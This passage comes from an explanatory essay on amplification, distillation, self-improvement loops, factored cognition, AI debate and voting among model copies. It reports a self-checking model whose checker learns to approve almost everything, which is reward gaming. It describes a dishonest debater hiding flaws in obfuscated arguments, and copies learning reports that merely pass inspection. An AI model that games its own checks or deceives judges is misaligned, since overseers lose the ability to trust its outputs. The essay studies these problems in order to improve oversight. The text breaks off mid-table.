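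*Chain-of-Agents* describes a filter for the training transcripts that drops runs with fewer than five interactions as too easy, removes wrong answers and redundant tool calls, and favours runs in which the agents reconsidered their work. The model then underwent reinforcement learning on questions it usually failed. It finally scored 55.3 per cent on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, against 53.2 per cent for the best comparable single model. The reduction in computation was more impressive than this small lead, as the model used 84.6 per cent fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than traditional multi-agent systems, with competitive results. The scores can't be credited to distillation alone because of the reinforcement learning.

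*AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the distillation step. Each team consisted of five copies of one model, which read one another's reasoning and revised their own over several rounds. The training data favoured cases where a copy had started out wrong and corrected itself after criticism. The most reliable distillation method used a separate model to score every step of the student's reasoning. On average, distillation improved a single model by 4.8 per cent, leaving it only slightly worse than the team. In a pilot study, a student trained only on final answers learned the particular task but carried little over to others. The Hex network similarly lost something by copying only the chosen move.

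Gains varied considerably around the average. Typical gains were 4 to 6 per cent on the kinds of problems used in training, but 1 to 3 per cent on unfamiliar kinds. When the team was organised differently, the best method raised accuracy on school mathematics only from 88.17 to 88.53 per cent. Increasing the teaching team from five copies to ten and twenty did not help the smallest student, and sometimes made it worse, while a student about thirteen times larger made modest and diminishing gains. Luo and colleagues conclude that the student's capacity limits what it can learn.

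In the main experiments, the team's members were also bigger than the student, with 32 billion weights against 8 billion or fewer. Part of the gain may therefore come from having a stronger teacher, whether or not that teacher is a team. In iterated amplification, the student has to learn from copies of itself, which are the same size.

The team may also have less to teach a single model than its cost suggests. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that one model playing all the roles in a single conversation matched or slightly beat teams of identical models, at much lower cost and without retraining. On such tasks, most of the benefit apparently came from the sequence of steps, which one copy could follow on its own.

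Some projects distil a method of working instead of the answers it produces. Zhang and colleagues recorded how a 480-billion-parameter model used code and helpers to read long inputs, then filtered the records and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Training took 48 hours on one chip. They aimed to teach the small model when to call a helper, so it still needed a team after training. It made substantial gains on their tests, but not in the later SEER comparison.

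Another approach is to train the model as a member of the team it will work in. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes a competitive-programming model that writes a solution, then checks and revises it over several rounds. Its developers first trained these skills separately, but in use the checker has to check the current model's solutions and the reviser has to use the current checker's feedback. They then trained one model on the complete sequence. This avoids the loss from distillation, but all the steps have to run every time.

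Compressing long reasoning is riskier. In on-policy self-distillation, one copy of a model receives a worked solution and acts as teacher, while another copy attempts the problem without it and learns to match the teacher's predictions. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) tested whether this training preserves a model's habit of searching for a solution, using five models that already reasoned at length before answering. The average scores of all five on competition mathematics fell. A teacher that has seen the solution has little need to search for it, so it may be a bad example for a student that hasn't.

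Both teams of agents produced data that somebody could check. Li and colleagues tested code and compared mathematical answers with known ones, and Luo and colleagues kept the reasoning that led to the known correct answer. These checks provide the external objective that amplification was supposed to do without. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a single model can absorb much of what a team does, but they can't show what happens when nobody knows which of the team's answers are right.

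### What limits repeated rounds

A model can try to supply the check itself. It writes many answers, judges them, and trains on the ones it judges good. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a quantity that governs how far this can go. Let J(f) be the average score of a model f, and let f[g] be the answers of f after a checker g has filtered them. The generation-verification gap is

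gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f)

and if distillation loses at most ε, one round of training improves the model by at least gap(f, g) − ε. These are Anthony and colleagues' two factors again, with filtering in place of search.

For example, suppose a model gets 60 per cent of problems right, but 70 per cent of the answers it accepts after checking are right. If training on the accepted answers captures eight points of that ten-point gap, the next model scores 68 per cent. To improve again, its accepted answers must be right more than 68 per cent of the time, and a checker that was good enough to catch the old model's mistakes may miss the subtler ones that remain.

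When Song and colleagues repeated the process, the gap shrank to nothing within a few rounds. It did not last longer in larger models, although models with more initial training tended to start with a larger gap relative to their room for improvement. The answers also became less varied, which left the checker less to choose from. Very small models had no gap to begin with, and most models could not improve their own recall of facts, since a model that hasn't learned a fact can't recognise the right answer either. When different models did the writing and the checking, the gap grew with the checker's ability and shrank with the writer's.

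These were models from 2024 and earlier, with one quick check per answer, and the exact number of rounds should not be taken as a law. Later work has found worse than a plateau, however. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAIL*, ran three rounds of self-distillation on agents that carry out household tasks in a text simulation. The teacher was the current model with a summary of earlier experience, and the student had to do as well without the summary. The trained student then became the next teacher. With a model of 8 billion weights, which completed 57.0 per cent of unfamiliar tasks before training, two existing methods (OEL and SDPO) rose once and then collapsed:

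| Method (tasks completed, %) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEL | 66.7 | 61.7 | 41.4 |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 70.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| SDPO | 66.1 | 64.1 | 49.2 |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 72.1 | 73.2 | 75.3 |

Jin and colleagues found that learning to work without the summaries had also made the model worse at using them, and therefore a worse teacher. ReSAIL therefore concentrates training on the steps where the summary most changes the teacher's behaviour, and penalises the student for losing the teacher's way of using the summary.

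They also tested each part separately on a smaller model that started at 39.6 per cent. Choosing the most informative steps raised its score to 61.5 per cent in the first round, but the score fell to 37.8 per cent by the third. Preserving the ability to teach raised the score less at first, to 49.0 per cent, but it reached 53.9 per cent by the third round. A large gain in one round therefore does not reliably predict later results. These experiments did not use teams of copies, but iterated amplification has a similar double requirement, since each model has to answer whole questions and also be a good helper in the next team.

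Training can go wrong faster when the same weights produce the answers and check them. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes two causes. The checker is likely to be overconfident about the answers the model produces most easily, and training can increase the reward either by improving the answers or by making the checker more lenient. With no safeguard, the checker came to approve almost everything, and over 400 training steps the score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points, to well below its starting level.

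A rising internal score therefore can't show that the loop is working. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) reports a much milder case of drift in a model that trained on its own tests of matching text to images. Between steps 450 and 600, its internal pass rate rose from 46.3 to 56.6 per cent, while its average on a broad set of outside benchmarks slipped from 60.41 to 60.16. Over the whole run both measures improved and were closely correlated, but finding that out still required the outside benchmarks.

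The gap can stay open if the checker improves along with the writer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write mathematical proofs and another to find faults in them. Mathematicians scored the first proofs and the quality of the early criticisms, so that the checker could not earn a reward by giving a bad proof the right mark for an invented reason. As the proofs became harder to judge, many runs of the checker examined each one, and further runs examined the faults they reported. A proof received a low mark only if the further runs confirmed enough of these faults, and full marks only if no run found a real fault. These marks became training data for the next checker.

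This is iterated amplification applied to checking. Many copies together judge a proof more reliably than one, and a single model learns to reproduce their judgment. The last two rounds used no human marks, and in spot checks the process's marks agreed well with the experts'. The final system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam examination, where the best human score was 90. Distillation had improved the single model, but this score still required another round of amplification, with a pool of 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 checks of each proof, and up to 16 rounds of revision.

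In some kinds of work, such as solving integrals, answers are easy to check. *LADDER* (2025) uses such checks to train a model on simpler versions of problems it can't yet solve. The trained model scored 73 per cent on the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a university contest, and 90 per cent when it could also practise in this way on variants of the test problems.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, found the same pattern in a survey of 1,250 papers. Self-improvement is strongest where a formal proof checker or something similar supplies the signal, and weakest where the model relies on its own judgment alone. The survey can't separate the effect of the checker from other differences between the tasks, but the controlled experiments suggest the same pattern. Human groups do work that varies widely in how easily it can be checked. A software company can test much of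 its code, while a laboratory may wait years to learn whether it chose the right problem. Chen and colleagues add that better checking would solve only part of the laboratory's difficulty, because someone must first decide what is worth checking.

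## Whether hard problems can be split into parts

In most of the experiments so far, somebody already knew how to split the task. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, for instance, wrote a program that halves a chain of shuffles, and then tested whether a model could learn from the results. The substitution argument requires much more, because its third premise is that the work of a whole laboratory or company divides into parts that separate copies can do. Nobody has a program that divides up the search for a new drug, for example.

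### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought, the non-profit that wanted to amplify workers who have very little time, studied a strong version of this premise. Its *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a larger form of the 15-minute tree described earlier, in which everyone in the tree can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. One person can't learn enough physics in 15 minutes to explain what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. Ought asked which tasks, if any, even the whole tree couldn't do.

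The factored cognition hypothesis is that people or machines can solve complex intellectual tasks by repeatedly splitting them into easier, self-contained subtasks. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) calls a subtask self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing anything about the wider task. A person working on one piece of a hard physics problem would not need to know that the problem was about physics.

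A more exact version of the hypothesis fixes a worker and a time limit. A task then factors if it can be split into a tree of subtasks, each of which the worker can do within the limit using only the question and the answers from the level below. People with pencils and enough time can carry out any computation, so in this form the hypothesis is almost trivially true. Nearly all the disagreement is about two more conditions it needs to be useful. The workers have to find the tree themselves, under the same time limit, and the tree has to be small enough to run.

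The substitution argument could hold even if the hypothesis is false. Members of a laboratory know its goal, and some spend years on one part of the work. Copies can also receive the background to a project along with their own part. There is a special reason to use small pieces in iterated amplification. As a reader of Goldhaber and Evans's essay explains, it is easy to collect many examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but very hard to collect examples of what they do in ten years.

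How well a task divides depends largely on what one worker has to tell the next. When the parts are independent, as in classifying the entries of a long list, a helper needs only its own entries. When the parts must be done in order, each helper also needs to know how things stand after the previous step. This is easy to pass on in chess, where the position on the board is nearly all that matters, though teams can still do much worse on sequential planning because of difficulty coordinating. Work is hardest to divide when the difficulty is in forming new concepts over months, because the next worker needs to understand those concepts and the person who formed them may not know how to write them down.

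### Can messages carry understanding?

Ngo claims in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* that projects longer than a year can almost always be divided into parts that don't require full global context. Each part can be anything an expert does in a year, which leaves plenty of time to learn a field. He could therefore be right even if Ought's workers, who have 15 minutes each, would fail.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the version with short-lived workers in a 2018 exchange with Christiano. His workers each have a single day, like those in Christiano's example of the relativity textbook, and they start with only arithmetic but can learn some algebra. Yudkowsky asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes. Comparing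 a second derivative to acceleration gives a beginner some idea of what it is, but Yudkowsky doubted that any such comparison would let someone without calculus use the method in an engineering design.

The workers could always carry out the steps of an intelligent program, just as the man in John Searle's thought experiment answers Chinese messages by following rules, without understanding Chinese. But then the intelligence would be in the program, which someone would have to write first.

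Yudkowsky also argued that more steps need not produce better answers. A network that chooses better Go moves when it runs for longer may stop improving, and imitating and repeating it will not then help. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers. He thought the rest of the dispute was about how far intellectual work can be decomposed, and he wanted to test this on simple tasks where their intuitions differed. Inventing Hessian-free optimisation was unsuitable as a test because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

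History partly supports each view. Humanity got from arithmetic to calculus by passing messages, since nobody is born knowing either. But the people who took the decisive steps had years to absorb what others had written, while the workers Yudkowsky describes have a day.

A superhuman copy would already know calculus, but not concepts that nobody has written down yet. The lidar example from the comments on Ngo's essay is about such concepts. The commenter could judge changes to the lidar quickly because of a month or two of work beforehand. The commenter also imagined giving a skilled tinkerer a strange machine unlike anything on the internet. After weeks of taking it apart and reassembling it, the tinkerer could suggest good improvements after a second's thought. The commenter added that no text in a context window would turn GPT-2 into its much more capable successor, GPT-3.

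When Ngo classed the lidar work as a one-month task, the commenter replied that month-long tasks differ too much to belong together. The commenter argued that a language model might soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, which takes a person a month, but that novel lidar research was "forever beyond" such models without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, though he expected less time between them than the commenter did. He also thought that summarising the book was harder than it looked, because an expert who spends a month on it also explores a rich set of connected concepts. Matching the expert's summary would therefore take much longer than producing a passable one.

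"Forever" now looks too strong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lists novel mathematical research among the things that AI systems already do. But a model working through a problem in a single context can form new concepts without having to pass them on. For a team of copies, the lidar example is a handover problem. When the first copy's context is full, the next copy needs what the first one learned, and written notes may leave out exactly what made the first copy quick. A developer can also train the model on the month's work and then copy the result, which a laboratory can't do with its lidar designer. How well this works depends on the distillation step, and experiments on that step have mostly used tasks with known answers.

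### Ought's experiments with people

Ought (2018) reported in July that it had built two programs, Mosaic and Patchwork, for experiments on splitting questions among people who don't know the whole problem. That autumn it also ran an experiment called Relay to see which strategies people came up with when they didn't have to use a tree of questions and answers, according to its year-end progress update (Ought, 2018).

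In the experiment Goldhaber and Evans describe, each player worked on a programming problem for up to ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen them. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both an insight and a working program. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that a single player would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The 103 programmers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

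The result is less bad than it looks, because 48 hours spread over 40 problems is 72 minutes each, which a single player might also have needed, and only 25 of the problems ever had more than five players. On one unsolved problem, the answer was off by one part in a hundred million. The longest chain is more informative. Forty-one people worked on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, for almost seven hours if they used their full turns, and a one-line bug was still there at the end. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the code, which nobody could do in ten minutes.

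One player recalled sometimes spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. The turns that went well began with a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which the player could do without understanding the whole problem. Some players spent their turns tidying the notes for later players.

Relay tested handovers more than factored cognition, because every player could see the whole problem. Goldhaber and Evans draw no firm conclusion from it. The players were new to the game and might have improved, and there was no proper comparison with people working alone. The time limit also hurts people more than it would hurt copies, which can read ten pages in seconds. But a copy that reads quickly can still miss a bug if the notes omit what the code is supposed to do.

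In 2019 Ought returned to the tree structure with Mosaic, where each participant saw only one subtask. It then tried the easier problem of evaluating arguments that somebody else had already divided into steps, which it calls factored evaluation. The arguments were for claims about film reviews, and each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the other steps. Together they could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, because the arguments for false claims contained implausible steps.

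All of these groups were tiny compared with the trees the theory describes. If a hard problem takes a million small contributions, fifty volunteers will fail at it whether the hypothesis is true or false. A success would have been much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the failures are against it.

### Summarising a book in pieces

Once language models could do the small tasks, researchers could run bigger trees of them. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied the idea to whole novels. The model, a version of GPT-3, could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A fixed program cut each book into chunks, and the model summarised every chunk, then summarised the summaries until one was left. Each step made the text five to ten times shorter, so a 100,000-word novel would shrink to between 10,000 and 20,000 words, then a few thousand,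 then a few hundred. To preserve some context, the model also saw as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit.

People trained the model by writing sample summaries of short passages and choosing the better of two summaries the model had written. They could do this without reading the book, and Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same judgments on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example. For the final test, the researchers used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model had not seen. They paid two people to read each book, write a summary and rate the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15 per cent scored 5, but on average they were far worse than the human ones.

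Some of the failures came directly from splitting the books. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage. Summaries may also drop a clue in a mystery because it looks unimportant until the last chapter, or miss a slow build-up of resentment because each detail is too small to include. Errors also accumulated as passage summaries were combined into longer ones, and the whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any individual step.

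Current models can read all of *Pride and Prejudice* at once, so they no longer need to summarise it in parts. But a large company's records don't fit in any context window, and a copy reading one department's files can misread a sentence because it lacks context from elsewhere. A better coordinator might send each copy the context it needs. Wu and colleagues used a fixed method to split the text, and they doubt that even a learned method would help with a theme spread thinly across the whole book.

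### A million moves in a row

Small errors compound in long tasks, as they did in the chain of shuffles. The research group EleutherAI measured this effect by giving GPT-3 nested arithmetic problems. When the model split the simplest problems and worked out one level at a time, it got 66 per cent right, against 15 per cent when it answered directly. With three levels of nesting, accuracy fell to 17 per cent with splitting and 2 per cent without.

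In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) fixed this by correcting errors at every step. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models of the time, working alone, could reliably manage only five or six disks.

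Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. The copy received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Several copies answered independently, and the system accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a copy is wrong with probability *e*, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer (the worst case), the accepted answer is right with probability

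1 / (1 + (*e* / (1 − *e*))ᵏ)

With one error in every hundred votes, the chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake is:

| Lead required (*k*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a perfect run (%) | 0 | 0 | 34 | 98.9 | 99.99 |

The required vote lead, *k*, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes. The actual error rate was closer to one in a thousand, *k* = 3 was enough, and the system solved the puzzle without error.

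Voting works here because the steps are tiny. If each copy made a thousand moves before the vote, correct copies would still agree, but with an error rate of 1 per cent per move, hardly any would be correct. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the job would cost more than ten thousand times as much. Voting also requires copies to make different mistakes, and a few steps were harder than the average error rate would predict, including one that took 18 rounds. The system discarded very long or badly formatted answers, since these tended to come from confused copies, which reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

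The result shows that a task whose steps must be done in order can be split extremely well. But in this task, the next copy needs to know only the positions of the 20 disks. The experimenters also supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. They say they tested execution but not insight, meaning the ability to come up with the plan. A short computer program can solve the same puzzle. In early work on multiplying large numbers, the experimenters also had copies propose ways to split the problem and vote on them, with promising results. They leave open whether there are important problems that can't be split this way, or whose splits would be impractical to find.

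### Arguments that fail although no step looks wrong

Voting also works only if copies can judge steps one at a time. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described arguments for which judging each step separately isn't enough. Barnes and Christiano were testing debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a human judge decides between them. Each debater can break its case into smaller claims and challenge the other's, until they are disputing something simple enough for the judge to decide. Like amplification, debate relies on splitting a problem that is too big for anyone to check whole.

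Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions. They found that the dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, meaning one with a wrong conclusion and a fatal error that neither debater could find.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater says it has no prime factors, picks a number X of suitable size, and offers two supporting claims: it has no prime factor below X, and none above X. At least one of these must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, which the example assumes neither debater can do. Each claim can be split again in the same way. After 20 rounds there are about a million claims, of which at most two are false, so a judge who checks a few at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

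In this case the judge might guess that something is wrong, because factoring is known to be hard. Barnes and Christiano described a more general method. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that this claim implies the answer, then supports the claim in the same way. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that twenty of them are all true is about one in a million. So the argument almost certainly contains false claims, but the debater may not know any better than anyone else which ones they are.

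Honest arguments can look the same. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, partly expanded honest arguments already had around 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of the claims at the bottom. The dishonest debater could always say there was probably a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to hold unless it has many. They called this a possibly important limit on both amplification and debate.

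A team of copies could run into this problem without any copy lying. If training rewards results that look right, copies may learn to write reports in which every part passes inspection. Human groups have the same problem, and mathematicians have believed some wrong proofs for years. Where a computer can check every step quickly, as in formal mathematics, no one has to guess where the flaw is.

The same essay is also relevant to the lidar example. An expert often has good reason to be 90 per cent confident of an answer but can't write out an argument for it that a layperson could follow step by step. The confidence comes from concepts and experience. An argument that doesn't rely on them may be very long and may not match how the expert thinks, so the expert would be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in it. A coordinator that breaks such a judgment into simple steps may produce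 an argument that is harder to check than the original judgment.

### What debate research has done about it

One remedy is to require the debater to write out its whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 protocol of this kind, in which a debater defending a piece of software would have to document how and why every part of it works. An honest debater can then always win with a reasonable amount of computation. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument written out so that a human can judge it may be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning was short.

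Brown-Cohen and colleagues' new protocol goes back to splitting but changes the opponent's job. A prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and an estimator assigns each one a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. A prover that has hidden a flaw it can't locate itself has no reliable way to do this, and on average it gains nothing. The estimator doesn't need much more computation than the prover.

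The drawback is that the protocol rejects some correct arguments. An argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion much. The protocol rejects unstable arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrects the definition.

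Li and colleagues, whose 2026 protocol covers the same class of problems, illustrate the difference with an example. Suppose an AI called Alice says that a majority of the papers in some field support a claim, and puts the share at two thirds. If the true share is half or less, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Her opponent Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random and has a chance of at least (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4 of catching her. Ten such picks expose her about 94 per cent of the time. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misdescribed paper would change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the protocol, he can instead win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to such an error.

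Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds case. If the debate goes down *d* levels, an honest Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and 99 subclaims per claim, he would need on the order of 4³ = 64 attempts, while the full tree has 99³, or about 970,000, claims at the bottom. Bob's method works for every individual question, whereas the earlier protocol's guarantee held only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. For a long chain of reasoning, where the conclusion needs all of its thousand steps to be right, ρ is 1,000, and choosing cleverly which steps to check doesn't reduce the work.

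These theorems assume that the debaters already know how the judge decides. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues pointed out that a model in training has to learn this from the verdicts. They constructed cases in which two cooperating debaters learn the right answers after a fixed number of mistakes, but two opposed debaters never learn them. They also studied judges who are sometimes wrong. In ordinary online learning, *k* wrong labels lead in the long run to little more than *k* extra mistakes. In debate, for any constant *d* above 1, some problems can be learned with *d* mistakes under a perfect judge, but *k* wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. A judge who is wrong in one debate out of a hundred could therefore train a model that is wrong much more often, and more training might not close the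 gap.

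## What copies add when they work separately

When nobody knows how to split a problem, many copies can each work on the whole problem alone, and one of their answers becomes the team's answer. The copies exchange no messages, so nothing is lost in communication, but the team outperforms a single copy only if the copies don't all fail on the same problems.

The system described earlier solves 80 per cent of problems, while three engineers together solve 87.5 per cent. If every attempt at every problem has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, two copies together solve 96 per cent, provided someone can recognise a correct solution. Real models lie somewhere between this case and one in which the system always fails on the same fifth of the problems, so that even a million copies solve only 80 per cent.

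### When a checker can recognise the answer

Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the attempts are independent, and a checker can pick out a correct one. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each copy has a 2 per cent chance (*p*) of solving a problem, and their attempts are independent, at least one of a hundred copies will solve it about 87 per cent of the time. Researchers call the share of problems with at least one correct attempt "coverage".

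Real coverage usually rises more slowly than this. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) traces the shortfall mainly to differences between problems. Attempts at any one problem are close to independent, but *p* varies from problem to problem. If *p* is 4 per cent on half the problems and zero on the rest, the average is still 2 per cent, but a hundred copies cover only 49 per cent of all the problems.

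The best-known early measurements come from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 answers per problem. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), coverage grew roughly as a power law in mathematics, programming and formal proofs. Bay and Yearick show that a power law appears when enough of the problems are very hard. The share of problems still unsolved after *n* attempts then shrinks like *n* to the power −α, so halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, or four times as many when α = 0.5.

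Bay and Yearick reanalysed those records and a second set. Most of the gain in coverage disappeared when the team had to choose its answer by vote:

| Model and problems | One answer right (%) | Vote right (%) | At least one answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, school mathematics, 10,000 attempts | 77 | 87 | 100 |
| Llama-3-70B, school mathematics, 10,000 attempts | 93 | 97 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, competition mathematics, 256 attempts | 27 | 45 | 88 |

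Coverage can also overstate a team's ability, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 52 different models 130 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and at least one model answered each question correctly. Fifty-two people guessing at random would almost certainly have done the same. When the questions came without options, there were 10 out of 79 that no model answered correctly.

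Improving a single copy of a model doesn't always improve the combined results of many copies. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that training on automatically checked answers can raise the success rate of a single attempt while shrinking the set of problems the model can solve in 256 attempts. When this happens, running extra copies of the model helps less.

Everything so far assumes a perfect checker. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that software tests can miss unusual cases and that automatic checkers for mathematics often accept only some of the valid answers. Wrongly accepting an answer does more harm here than wrongly rejecting one. Suppose *p* is 2 per cent and the checker accepts every right answer and one in a hundred wrong answers. Out of 10,000 attempts it accepts 200 right answers and 98 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is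 right two times in three. If it accepts one in ten wrong answers, that falls to about one time in six, and adding copies doesn't change either ratio.

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that going from 8 to 16 attempts per problem raised coverage from 60.3 to 68.9 per cent on a hard set of geometry problems. But the accuracy of the answers chosen with the help of a trained checker barely changed, going from 37.9 to 38.0 per cent. Extra copies help far more where a computer can check every step of a proof.

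### When the copies have to vote

Without a checker, the usual method is to take the most common answer. The classical justification is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. Suppose each voter chooses between two options and is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, the majority is more reliable than a single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With *p* = 60 per cent, the majority among 3 voters is right 65 per cent of the time, among 11 about 75 per cent, and among 101 about 98 per cent. If *p* is 40 per cent, the majority among 101 voters is right only 2 per cent of the time.

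For copies of one model, *p* has to be the success rate on each question, not the average over a whole test. The theorem then implies that voting helps on some questions and hurts on others. Suppose copies give the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, with the rest scattered. A vote among a thousand copies would almost never be right, so it would do worse than a single copy. Bay and Yearick conclude that voting can't score higher than the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct, however many copies vote.

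Voting often lowers accuracy on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single answers with votes among 64 answers on graduate-level science questions. According to Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 per cent of the questions for one small model and 65.7 per cent for another. Total scores may still have risen, if the gains on the other questions were larger than these losses.

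Voting can also do better than the two-option theorem suggests, because wrong answers to an open question may differ from each other, which lets the right answer win with less than half the votes. The smallest model in the table was right more than half the time on only 20 per cent of problems, but its most common answer was right on 45 per cent. The result changed little after the first 64 of the 256 attempts.

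Voting helped weaker models more. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports that an early version of voting raised a score on school mathematics by 17.9 points, and that the benefit shrinks as single answers improve. Models that reason at length before answering complicate this pattern, because their wrong answers may agree more often. Althoubi compared the same weights with reasoning switched on and off, at two model sizes and on five sets of problems. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. For the larger model on one set of competition problems, the probability rose from 30 to 49 per cent.

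But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right fell from 37 to 14 per cent on average, which left fewer problems where the right answer could win the vote only because the wrong answers were scattered. On the competition problems the two effects roughly cancelled out, and eight votes captured about a quarter of the possible improvement with or without reasoning.

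A large majority isn't strong evidence that the answer is right, either. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in about three quarters of cases, and the majority was wrong in 48 per cent of those. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the participants didn't record its exact version, though a small repeat with a recorded version showed similar overconfidence. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by the model's own signs of confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and none reliably beat a plain vote.

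### How many independent votes a team has

Survey researchers have a standard correction for voters who resemble one another, such as members of one household. If the average correlation between their errors is *r*, then *n* voters are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Write *v* for the variance of one vote. The sum of *n* votes has variance *n* × *v* from the votes themselves, plus *r* × *v* for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average, which is the same as for a smaller number of independent votes. As *n* grows, that number approaches 1/*r*.

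| Correlation (*r*) | 10 voters | 100 voters | 1,000 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A hundred copies whose errors correlate at 0.3 are equivalent to about 3.3 independent copies. If each copy is right 60 per cent of the time on a question with two options, Bay and Yearick's approximation puts the accuracy of a majority vote among an unlimited number of such copies at about 65 per cent, the same as for three independent copies.

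The formula is exact for averages, such as an estimate of a model's score, but only a rough guide to votes. For copies of one model, nearly all of *r* comes from the copies finding the same problems hard, and *r* does not measure whether their wrong answers agree. The smallest model in the first table had a correlation of 0.40, so by the formula its copies were equivalent to at most 2.5 independent votes. Yet voting raised its accuracy from 27 to 45 per cent, because its wrong answers tended to differ from one another.

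With that caution, the measured values are high:

| Voters | Correlation between errors | Most independent votes possible |
|---|---|---|
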